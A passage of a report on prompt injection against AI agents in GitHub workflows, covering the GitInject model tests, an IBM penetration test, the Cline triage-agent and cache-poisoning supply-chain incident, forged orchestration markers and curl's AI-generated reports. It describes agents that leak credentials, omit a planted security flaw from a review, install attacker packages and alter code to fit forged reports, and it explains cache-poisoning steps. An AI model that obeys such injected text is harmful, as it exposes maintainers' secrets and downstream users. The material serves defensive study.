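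Few workflow authors had added their own protection. The tool found a path from a stranger's text to a prompt or script in 881 workflows before it looked for access checks. A check built into the component blocked the path in 335 of them. Only 56 had an effective check written by the workflow's author, and some of those also had a built-in check.

Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the unknown cases for reporting, all in repositories that showed some sign of use. For 102 of them, the repository had no private channel for security reports, so the researchers asked the maintainers to open one before giving any details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they published, they had received 26 responses, and in 24 cases the maintainers had accepted the report or fixed the fault.

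The figure of 496 may overstate the danger, because the researchers checked whether a stranger's text could reach a privileged operation in each case but did not attack the projects to find out whether the model would obey. The count may also miss some cases, because the tool follows text that a workflow copies into a prompt. If a workflow passes only the issue's number and the agent fetches the issue itself, the agent reads the same words, but the tool would probably not detect the path. Wang and colleagues recommend that arrangement as safer because it keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but a fetched issue can still mislead the agent.

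### The same text in two places

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether models obey. Their tool, GitInject, creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs a real workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, and checks what happened to the repository. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario suited every workflow, so they attempted 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded with at least one model.

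The location of the text often mattered more than its content. The researchers placed equivalent instructions in a pull request's description and in a configuration file that the same pull request added. Project owners use such files to guide agents, and Anthropic's component includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" the file.

| Model | Attacks that worked from a pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
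|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

One of the two configuration-file attacks stole credentials. In the Gemini workflow, its instruction was to find the key for Google's service and put it in the review comment. All three Gemini models refused in all five attempts when this instruction was in the pull request's description, but complied in all five when it was in the configuration file. The researchers had made the key available to a stranger's pull request by switching the workflow to the riskier trigger, pull_request_target, which Google documents with a warning.

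The other attack needed no credentials and no shell. The pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness, along with a configuration file. The file contained an instruction that the agent should not comment on such code, and false evidence in the form of a claim that a separate security team reviewed it. No such team existed. Claude had reported the weakness without the file, but left it out of the review when the file was included. A maintainer who relied on that review would have merged the flaw.

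The researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of each attack and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with the original wording, all of them worked from the configuration file and none worked from the description. The file attacks also succeeded every time in workflows that the researchers built on GitLab, another code-hosting service, and on the AI platform Hugging Face. But on Hugging Face the credential theft also worked from the description, so the difference between the file and the description depends on the software around the model.

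Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks from both places, although Opus 4.7 still ran up the bill in the cost attack. Better models may close part of this gap. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the test, followed the file's instructions both times, so newer models are not always safer. The results are also uncertain because, with five attempts per combination, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

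A model trained to refuse orders in a description has learned to distrust that part of its input. That training doesn't protect it when a workflow copies a stranger's file into the part reserved for the owner. The model would then need some other reason to doubt the file.

### Attacks that simulated tests missed

Researchers usually test agents in simulations, where software intercepts each tool call and returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They tested 69 combinations of attack, model and task, and 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, and the other two benchmarks missed all of them.

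Many of the misses occurred because the simulated computer lacked a file that the attack needed. GitHub's standard step for fetching a project's code stores the repository's token in a file on the runner, and an attack told the agent to read that file and publish its contents. On GitHub, the command to read the file returns a working token. In a simulation, it returns nothing, so the benchmark records a failed attack even when the model follows the instruction.

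Simulations can also produce false positives. GitHub's real restrictions blocked eight attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, for instance because the sandbox hid the token or stopped the agent from contacting outside servers. In a separate case, a language model proposed hiding commands in the output of a failing test. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. It never worked from an outsider's account, because GitHub leaves a field empty for outside contributions and the workflow does not run without it.

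The miss rates are weak evidence about the benchmarks in general, because the benchmarks were not designed for build systems and six of the ten attack tasks in the comparison depended on details of a real runner. But the miss rates are a reason to be cautious about reassuring scores. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results in 79.7% of cases, more often than AgentDojo did, only because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

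### An assistant that repaired issues

All of these cases concern public workflows or demonstrations. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a company's proprietary assistant, which resolves GitHub issues. When a developer applies a special tag to an issue, the assistant copies the repository, looks for the fault and proposes a fix. In 2025 the researchers, who work at IBM Research, carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, on an isolated copy of the service.

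The assistant trusted strangers' reports too much. It compared the error messages in an issue with the code, but when the two disagreed, it often believed the issue. The testers could therefore describe an error that the code could not have produced and tell the assistant to change its working copy to match. The assistant then based its diagnosis on the altered code, which now supported the forged report.

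The attack also worked when the testers hid the instructions in a link with no visible text, which GitHub displays as blank space. When an attempt failed, the assistant explained why in its comments, so an attacker could refine the attack on a private repository before using it on the real target.

The testers then gained remote control of the computer that ran the assistant. The assistant's developers had allowed only shell commands that seemed harmless, but some of these can start other programs through little-known options, which the testers used in an issue. The computer also had access to cloud storage with copies of the other repositories that the assistant served. The company's monitoring did not flag any of this, because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

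The assistant's developers had treated the tag as a safeguard, on the grounds that anyone who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because the person who applies the tag may not be able to see the instructions. The person who tagged the issue also had no right to read other customers' repositories, and so could not have consented to that on anyone's behalf. The stranger's text had gained the permissions of the service, which were wider than those of the person who tagged the issue.

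## From one forged report to a compromised release

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts their own code into software that other people install, such as a code library, a developer tool or an automatic update. The victims get it from a source they already trust, so the attacker doesn't have to contact them directly.

A hijacked agent usually harms only the organisation that runs it, but it can start a supply-chain attack if there is a path from its workspace to something other people install. The path is direct if the agent holds a publishing token or can merge code into the next release, and indirect if its workspace only shares something with the release process, such as a machine or a store of saved files. The web shop's agent could release a malicious version of the shop, but this would be an ordinary break-in because nobody installs the shop's software. If the two developers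 also published a payment plug-in for other shops, and the agent could release it, the same forged issue could start a supply-chain attack.

The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant whose makers had reported five million installs. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. They probably got in through an agent that sorted Cline's incoming issues, although nobody has proved this.

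### The triage workflow

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude on every new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), one setting let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue, and another gave the agent shell access. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic's example of a triage workflow included the first setting, and that many projects copied the example although Anthropic's documentation called the setting risky.

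The maintainers had restricted the agent in other ways. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but could not change code. The only other secret it could reach directly was the key billed for its use of Claude. Cline's publishing tokens were in a separate workflow that released a test version every night, so a reviewer who looked only at the triage workflow would have seen little worth stealing.

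Adnan Khan, the researcher who had earlier found the branch-name flaw in tj-actions, noticed the weakness in late December. His *Clinejection* (2026) describes an issue title that posed as a tool error and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline, but the code could come from a stranger's fork, because GitHub makes a fork's commits available through the original project's address, as Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains. An npm package can also include a script that runs during installation, so the stranger's code would start before the agent could read it.

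Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository and reports that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt. He does not say how many attempts he made.

### How cache poisoning works

A build usually begins by downloading the libraries that the software needs. To save time, a workflow can store the downloaded folder in a cache under a short label called a key. If the next run finds an entry with the same key, it restores the folder instead of downloading everything again.

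Cline's nightly workflow made its cache key from the name of the operating system and a hash of the project's dependency list. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so any change to the list produced a new key and a fresh download. But the hash covered only the list, not the files in the stored folder. Anyone able to store an entry under the right key could fill it with altered files, and the next workflow to restore it would use them as if it had downloaded them itself. This attack is called cache poisoning. The right key was easy to work out in Cline's case because the dependency list was public.

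On GitHub, workflows that run on a repository's default branch can all read from and write to a shared cache, even if a workflow's author never set up caching. The triage workflow could therefore write to the cache that the nightly release workflow read, though nobody at Cline had meant to connect the two.

GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds its limit, which is 10 GB unless the owner pays for more. An attacker could therefore store more than 10 GB of junk to force out the genuine entries, then save new ones under the same keys. GitHub used to enforce the limit only every 24 hours. On 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub began enforcing it immediately, so an attacker could do all of this within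 a single workflow run. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the attack.

The attacker would then wait for the nightly release workflow, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. It would restore the poisoned folder and run the attacker's code in a job with three publishing tokens, one for npm and two for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's extension for code editors.

These tokens could be used to publish production releases as well as test versions. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. On npm, both kinds of release belonged to the same package. Cline later told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. But someone with a stolen token can upload a package directly, bypassing the workflow that requires approval.

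### From the first warning to the release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by e-mail. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

The next day Khan received an anonymous e-mail from someone who claimed to hold working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX (one of the two marketplaces). He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and had found no unauthorised releases.

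At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a Cline npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity, which sells package and build-pipeline monitoring, flagged the release 14 minutes later. The release remained the current version for almost eight hours. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one at 11:30.

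The program was identical to the previous release except for a new version number and an added installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's machine. The script did not start OpenClaw's background service, as Plate (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, so Likhith overstates what happened by describing OpenClaw as a persistent foothold for an attacker. Readers of the technology news site LWN added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a language model. Plate, whose employer Endor Labs also sells supply-chain security, thought the attack had "more the character of a prank".

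StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the bad version, which fits the package's normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. Automated builds and security scanners also download packages, so the download count is not a count of affected developers. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), taken from another blog, equates downloads with machines. Microsoft saw what it called a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

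The official advisory, carried by OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the incident as low severity, which is reasonable for an unwanted but harmless program. But the rating is a poor measure of the flaw's danger, because the same installation script could have stolen every password on a developer's machine. If the thief had all three tokens by early February, they could also have put malicious code in the editor extension, which many developers update automatically.

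### Why a token still worked

Cline deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. To check its work, the team looked at npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens, which listed no active ones. The exposed token did not appear on that page and still worked. The anonymous e-mail was therefore right about the npm token, but it may have been wrong about OpenVSX, because Cline had replaced both marketplace tokens.

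After Khan forwarded the e-mail, Cline could have tested the old token directly. Cline later told him it should have investigated "rather than treating our rotation as complete". Its new procedure requires staff to confirm that the credential no longer works instead of relying on a management page.

Cline also had little or no need for the token. According to Likhith, earlier legitimate releases had used trusted publishing, npm's version of the short-lived tokens that PyPI accepts. Plate found that Cline had apparently left the older method enabled too, although npm recommends restricting it. Cline now publishes only with short-lived tokens.

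### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the triage workflow and reports that a third party used the exposed token. It does not show how the third party got the token.

There is solid evidence that somebody tried the attack on Cline's real repository. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2026) reports that he recovered a deleted issue from 28 January by searching GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had copied Cline's repository at 03:39 UTC and opened the issue 12 minutes later. The issue's title closely followed the ones Khan had used in his tests. Within about five minutes the account had closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed more test issues until 31 January.

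All this happened before Khan published anything about the flaw. But he had run his tests on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the account's owner found the method there.

Khan denies that the account was his. In an update quoted by the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he says that he "did NOT conduct overt testing on Cline's repository" and used only a copy. Bargury did much of the investigation with Raptor, an AI tool built on Claude Code, and published its working notes. *Claude Code transcript* (2026) records that Raptor first concluded with medium confidence, based on timing and technique, that Khan ran the account. It reversed that conclusion after he denied it. The account's tests also sent signals to a different address from Khan's, which supports his denial without proving it.

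It is less certain that the attempt succeeded. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package that would fetch another script, but the account's owner deleted that script and Bargury could not recover it. None of Bargury, Khan or Cline has published a log showing what the agent did.

Khan did find traces of a poisoned cache. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly releases failed during the cleanup of a standard GitHub step, and the cleanup produced no output. Such failures are very rare in normal use, but Cacheract can cause them. They suggest that someone's altered files had reached the release job, but they do not show who that person was or whether any tokens left the machine. Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

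The weakest connection is between the account and the release on 17 February. Bargury's published report attributes both to the same person with high confidence. But the working notes from the day before the report give only low confidence to the claim that this account published the package, citing "No direct evidence", and the report adds none. The account's owner could have passed the token to someone else, or several people could have exploited the same flaw.

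News reports often leave out this uncertainty. The Hacker News lists the steps of the attack that Khan described and adds that "this is exactly what happened". Snyk, a partner of Cline, writes that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the workflow by then, so if the thief got the token through the triage agent, they must have stolen it earlier and used it on 17 February. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, by contrast, says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token.

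The triage agent is still the most likely route. The attempt, the cache failures, the e-mail and the release happened in the order this route would produce, and no other explanation has comparable evidence.

### Would removing one link have stopped it?

Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release of version 2.3.0, whatever route the thief had taken, but it would not have protected users before then, when the thief may already have held all three tokens.

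The other links matter only if the attacker did use the triage agent. In that case, a prompt answer to Khan's first report would have been enough, since it arrived 27 days before the issue that Bargury recovered. Several technical changes would also have broken the chain:

- **Who could start the agent.** If Cline had limited the agent to people with write access to the repository, a stranger's issue would not have started it.
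- **The title in the prompt.** Taking it out would probably not have helped, because the agent would have met the same words when it fetched the issue.
- **The shell.** Without a way to run commands, the agent could not have installed the package or flooded the cache. Khan also advised removing the agent's tools for writing and editing files.
- **The shared cache.** If the release job had downloaded its libraries afresh, the attacker's code would have stayed in the triage job, with the Claude key and a token for editing issues. Khan's advice was to accept the slower build.
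- **The power of the nightly tokens.** With a separate package and publisher for test versions, the stolen tokens could have reached only the people who install those.

Short-lived tokens would have prevented the release on 17 February, because a token taken from a nightly run would have expired long before. But they do not protect a release job that restores a poisoned cache, as the mistralai and guardrails-ai cases show. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, suffered a similar attack in the same month, May 2026, again with no agent involved. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker poisoned a build cache, extracted a token during the run and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, stresses that nobody stole an npm token. Cline's decision to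 stop using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials also closes this route.

GitHub, which also runs npm, has since changed some of the defaults behind these attacks. Ose and Steindler (2026), writing for GitHub in July, list a read-only cache for untrusted workflows among the changes. This would stop the attack at the cache step if GitHub counts a workflow started by a stranger's issue as untrusted. They also announce that version 12 of npm's command-line tool will not run installation scripts by default and will block packages fetched directly from a code repository. The issue title that Khan tested relied on both an installation script and a package fetched from a repository, and OpenClaw was installed through an installation script. An agent with a shell could still follow an instruction to download and run a program another way.

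### The same chain without an agent

The compromise of Ultralytics in December 2024 followed nearly the same steps 14 months earlier, with no language model involved.

| Link | Ultralytics, December 2024 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text | The branch name of a pull request | Probably the title of an issue |
| How the text led to a command | A shell parsed it as code | An agent followed it as an instruction |
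| Route to the release job | Poisoned build cache | Probably a poisoned build cache |
| Release built by the project's own workflow | Two versions with a cryptocurrency miner | None found |
| Release uploaded with a leftover token | Two more versions | One version, which installed OpenClaw |
| Time available | About 12 hours for the first version | About eight hours |

The leftover tokens are especially similar, because both projects had already moved to trusted publishing. *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* quotes PyPI's advice after the incident that a project can revoke a token it no longer uses if its releases keep appearing through trusted publishing. Cline's maintainers could have followed the same advice on npm.

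The attacker in the Ultralytics case had already combined hostile text with cache poisoning and credential theft, although Cline's post-mortem suggests that combining prompt injection with the other two is new. Only the way the text became a command was different. Attackers can also start from a low-privilege job without involving an agent. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*, Khan describes how he began with a script injection in a minor repository, in a workflow that only tested some variables, and found a way to compromise the main repository of Angular, Google's widely used web framework. Google has fixed the flaw.

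The agent made the first step harder to prevent, because an environment variable would have fixed the Ultralytics workflow but not Cline's. But an agent is less dependable for the attacker, because a model may refuse the injected instruction, while a vulnerable shell script runs the injected command every time.

Cline compared its set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access". A project can unknowingly grant much the same access by adding a triage agent, even if none of its scripts contains an injection fault. Cline has removed its triage agents and says that any replacement will be read-only and have no shell.

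## Proof of origin and proof of truth

npm accepted the unauthorised Cline release because the uploader held a working token. The token was genuine, but Cline's maintainers had not made the release. The operator of an agent can make a similar mistake with a report, by taking a valid key or a trusted author's name as a sign that the contents are right.

### Four properties of a report

Suppose the web shop's agent reads a message claiming that the payment signature check rejects valid payments and recommending that the shop turn the check off. The message's origin is whoever wrote it. Its integrity is intact if nobody changed it on its way to the agent. It is true if the check does reject valid payments. Its remedy is safe if turning off the check would leave the shop in a state the developers would accept.

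None of these properties guarantees another. A developer writing under their own name can be honestly mistaken about a fault that an anonymous stranger reports correctly. A true report can also recommend a dangerous repair, such as removing the check because it rejects valid payments. If the payment company has started signing with a new key, the shop should install that key and keep the check.

Software can often establish a message's origin and integrity by calculation. Whether the message's claims are true depends on the state of the shop, so somebody has to examine it. Whether a proposed remedy is safe also depends on what else the change would affect and how much risk the developers will accept, and an attacker has good reason to leave these details out of the report.

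### What a signature establishes

The shop's check relies on digital signatures. The payment company has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It computes a code, the signature, from each notice and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the notice. If a single character of the notice changes, the signature no longer fits, and producing a new one without the secret key is not feasible. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this text.

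The person who signed a notice may be a thief who stole the key. A stranger can also copy a genuine notice and send it again, so the shop has to check that each notice names a particular order and that nobody has used that notice before. If the payment company's records are wrong, the company will sign a false notice.

Few of the reports that agents read are signed. On GitHub, the account name serves a similar purpose, because GitHub checks each user's login and shows who posted what. It protects integrity less well than a signature would, since the author of an issue can edit it after a maintainer has approved it. An approval is a real safeguard only if it applies solely to the text the maintainer read.

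### Build provenance

People can also use signatures to verify how software was built. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, the build service signs a statement, called provenance, that identifies the source code and the build process. The recommended format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signing a record of each step in making software, including its inputs and outputs. Users can check the provenance to confirm that a package came from the expected repository and build service.

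Such a check could have caught the Cline release, because somebody uploaded it directly instead of building it with the project's release workflow. SLSA gives a similar example, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload an altered file from the testing company Codecov.

According to SLSA, its specification does not cover code quality, producers who publish malicious software on purpose, or the trustworthiness of other packages that the software uses. It also offers little protection against a misled agent. If the web shop's developers published a payment plug-in, and their agent removed its signature check because of a forged error, the provenance would correctly trace the weakened plug-in to the developers' repository. Requiring a second person to review each change might catch the removal if that person doubted the agent's explanation.

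In the May 2026 attack on TanStack, the malicious packages had valid signed provenance because the attacker had taken a token from the genuine release job and signed with it. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, concluded that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended.

SLSA (2026) agreed that the signatures were valid but rejected reports that the packages met its Build Level 3. That level requires isolation between builds, which the build service did not provide. Better isolation would probably have kept the poisoned cache out of the release. But users could not tell from the signature whether the build service met Level 3.

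### Four hard cases

| Report | Origin | Integrity | Truth | Safety of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine log line that quotes a stranger | The server wrote the line and the stranger wrote the quoted words | Intact | The stranger did send those words, but they may be false | Unknown |
| A ticket into which an employee pasted a customer's message | The employee posted it and the customer wrote it | The employee may have shortened or changed it | Unknown | Unknown |
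| A real bug with a harmful proposed fix | Any | Intact | True | Harmful |
| An error event sent with a valid public key | Unknown | Probably intact | Unknown | Unknown |

The web shop's server could sign each log line when writing it, so that nobody could alter the log unnoticed. If a stranger then requested a page whose name was a sentence blaming the payment library, the server would log and sign that request too. The signed line would accurately record the request, but an agent that treated the sentence inside it as the server's own statement would be making the same mistake as DenyHosts.

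The ticket system correctly records which employee posted the pasted message, but the agent needs to know who wrote it. The Kings_Herald backdoor request had the same problem, because the project's own bot filed it on a player's behalf. A support desk can show which words are the customer's by putting them in a separate, labelled field, but this works only if employees use the field.

The payment company's key change is an example of a real bug with a harmful fix. A developer could confirm every detail of the bug and still be wrong to switch off the check. The public key on an error event does not identify the sender, since any visitor can copy it.

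### Author checks and orchestration markers

With an author check, an agent acts on text only if its writer holds a given role in the project. GitHub attaches a role to every issue and comment, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor. These roles are imprecise because a member of an organisation who keeps that membership private appears as a contributor, just like an outsider who once had a change accepted. A check that admits only members will therefore exclude some staff, and one that admits contributors will let in some outsiders.

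Author checks are especially useful for orchestration markers, the hidden notes that a project's own agents and tools use to pass claims, states and approvals to each other. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 of these markers in 178 projects. Language models read 986 of them, and ordinary scripts read the other 533. In one project, several agents share a list of issues. An agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. In another project, a script reads a marker to decide which specialised agent gets an issue.

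The markers are plain text in public threads, so anyone who can comment can type one. A stranger could forge a claim to make the agents leave a security report alone. Nakibly and Babo expect attackers to start with the 47 markers, in 10 projects, that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a bypassed check. Of these 47 markers, 28 belong to a single family.

They saw no attack that copied a marker in real use. The closest case was a hidden note in an issue on Microsoft's agent-framework repository. In it, the attacker told the triage agent that the issue had already passed review, but used an invented format.

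This is only mildly reassuring. Nakibly and Babo had complete data on new issues and pull requests for four months, but only a small sample of comments, where a forger would be most likely to post and where almost half of the markers appeared. Most of the projects are obscure. The median repository has one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so few attackers will have studied its markers. Nakibly and Babo did not examine the software that reads the markers, so it is unknown how many projects would act on a forged one. Meanwhile, the number of projects using such markers in new issues and pull requests rose from 11 in June 2026 to 69 in September.

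An author check would reject few of these projects' markers, because insiders wrote 94% of them and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. The check also suits approvals particularly well, because an approval counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it, whereas the truth of a bug report doesn't depend on who wrote it. Once the reader has established who gave the approval and what it covers, little remains to verify.

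If the project's own agents can post approvals, a stranger might still mislead one into posting a genuine marker from a trusted account, which would pass the author check. An approval can also become outdated when the code changes. One project's review marker includes the fingerprint of the approved commit, so a reader can detect the change and reject the approval. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo recommend replacing hidden comments with a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

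### When a second alert adds nothing

An agent can corroborate an ordinary bug report by looking for a second signal that supports it. The second signal is only useful if it would probably be absent if the report were false. That condition fails when one outsider can cause both the report and the signal.

Suppose the web shop's checkout is broken on 50 of 1,000 nights (all figures here are invented). The error feed reports a broken checkout on 45 of those 50 nights (90%). It also reports one on 95 of the other 950 nights (10%), because of strangers and harmless glitches. When the feed reports a fault, the probability that the fault is real is therefore 45 / (45 + 95), or 32%.

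Suppose the alert for missing pages also fires, and is just as reliable, firing on 90% of nights with a broken checkout and 10% of other nights. If the two signals were independent, both would appear on about 40.5 nights with a real fault and 9.5 without one, and the probability of a real fault would rise to 81%. But a stranger who sends ten false errors can easily request 101 missing pages too. If such strangers cause most of the feed's false reports, the alert might also fire on 90% of the nights with false reports. Both signals would then appear on 85.5 nights without a fault, and the probability would still be 32%.

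Instead, the agent could ask the payment company how many payments went through in the last hour. Suppose the answer is zero on 90% of nights when the checkout is broken and on 10% of other nights, and that strangers cannot influence the number.

| What the agent knows | Nights with a broken checkout | Other nights | Probability that the checkout is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
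| The error feed reports a fault | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| The log alert fires too, if it is independent | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| The log alert fires too, if the same strangers cause both | 40.5 | 85.5 | 32% |
| The error feed reports a fault and there are no payments | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| The error feed reports a fault but payments are normal | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. A second signal multiplies the odds of a real fault by this ratio:

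P(second signal | fault and first signal) / P(second signal | no fault and first signal)

The ratio is 9 for an independent alert (0.9 / 0.1) and 1 for an alert that the same stranger causes (0.9 / 0.9). For the same reason, ten copies of one error, or a ticket that repeats the error message, add almost no evidence.

An attacker can weaken even the payment company's evidence by choosing when to send the false report. At four in the morning, the shop might have an 80% chance of receiving no payments for an hour even when nothing is wrong. A false report sent then would often coincide with such an hour, and finding no payments would raise the probability that the report is true only from 32% to 35%. A test purchase would be better evidence because its result does not depend on how many customers are buying.

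The 81% also covers only the claim that the checkout is broken, not the claim that the signature check is the cause. In the telemetry attack by Pasquini and colleagues, confirming that the errors were real would have made the false explanation seem more believable. To test the claimed cause, the agent could run a recent genuine payment notice through a separate copy of the signature check. If the copy accepts the notice, the check is not rejecting all valid payments.

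### Reproducing a bug

Running that test is an attempt to reproduce the bug, which means making the reported fault happen under controlled conditions. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program and code library that runs on billions of devices. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), his guide for people who report security holes, he asks for a reproducer, ideally a self-contained script that the maintainers can build and run to see the problem. The reproducer helps prove that the problem is real, and the maintainers can later turn it into an automatic test for the fix. If the reporter doesn't supply one, the maintainers have to write it.

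A working reproducer shows that the software behaves as described, but the behaviour may be intended. The curl project often receives reports of behaviour that its documentation already explains or warns against. A failed attempt to reproduce a bug doesn't prove the report false, because some bugs appear only on certain machines or with unusual timing. Reproducing a bug also doesn't test the proposed fix.

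The reporter's script is also untrusted code, and if the web shop's agent runs it on the build machine, it can steal the deployment token. The agent should run it only on a disposable machine that has no secrets, no network connection and no cache that a release job will read. Even there, a hostile script can mislead the agent by printing a convincing crash message without ever calling the software. The agent can avoid this by writing a new test from the description, but that takes more work.

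The test also has to run on the real code. The assistant that IBM's researchers tested sometimes changed its copy of the code to match a forged error report. Reproducing the error in that copy would have shown only that the assistant had made the change.

### What checking costs curl

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, and seven experienced maintainers assessed them, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Each assessment took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers.

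Most of that work was wasted. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the others were fabrications generated by language models. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) dissects one that described a nonexistent function, a made-up debugging session and a crash that does not happen. Most people who sent such reports were not attackers. curl paid a bounty for real vulnerabilities, and with a language model, trying for one took almost no effort.

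According to LWN, Stenberg tried measures aimed at the senders. A form that asked whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

Checking who wrote each report would not have solved this problem. Most of curl's security reports come from people who have never contacted the project before, many of them under pseudonyms. Accepting reports only from known contributors would have kept out most reports of real vulnerabilities along with the invented ones.

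The invented reports have since almost disappeared. curl left HackerOne, its reporting platform, on 1 February and returned in March to much better submissions. Asked what the project had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that, by October, all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI. They were typically accurate, though far too long, and often included a good reproducer.

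As the reports improved, checking them all became even harder, because there were more plausible reports and each took longer to assess than an absurd one. The maintainers refused all security reports in July 2026, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the month as a great relief with virtually no downsides for the maintainers, although it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. By late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026).

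That flood led to the present policy. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, and it handles only more serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this a survival strategy. He expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it. The maintainers mark each report as awaiting assessment, and Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to comment before the maintainers decide. Curl's official policy still rules out bounties and any other reward.

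Checking reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells software security tools. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour. The vendor has an interest in making such scans look wasteful, and half an hour is an assumption, but curl's experience suggests it is not too high. A team with a backlog like this has good reason to let an agent act on unchecked reports, and an attacker can hide a forged report among the many others.

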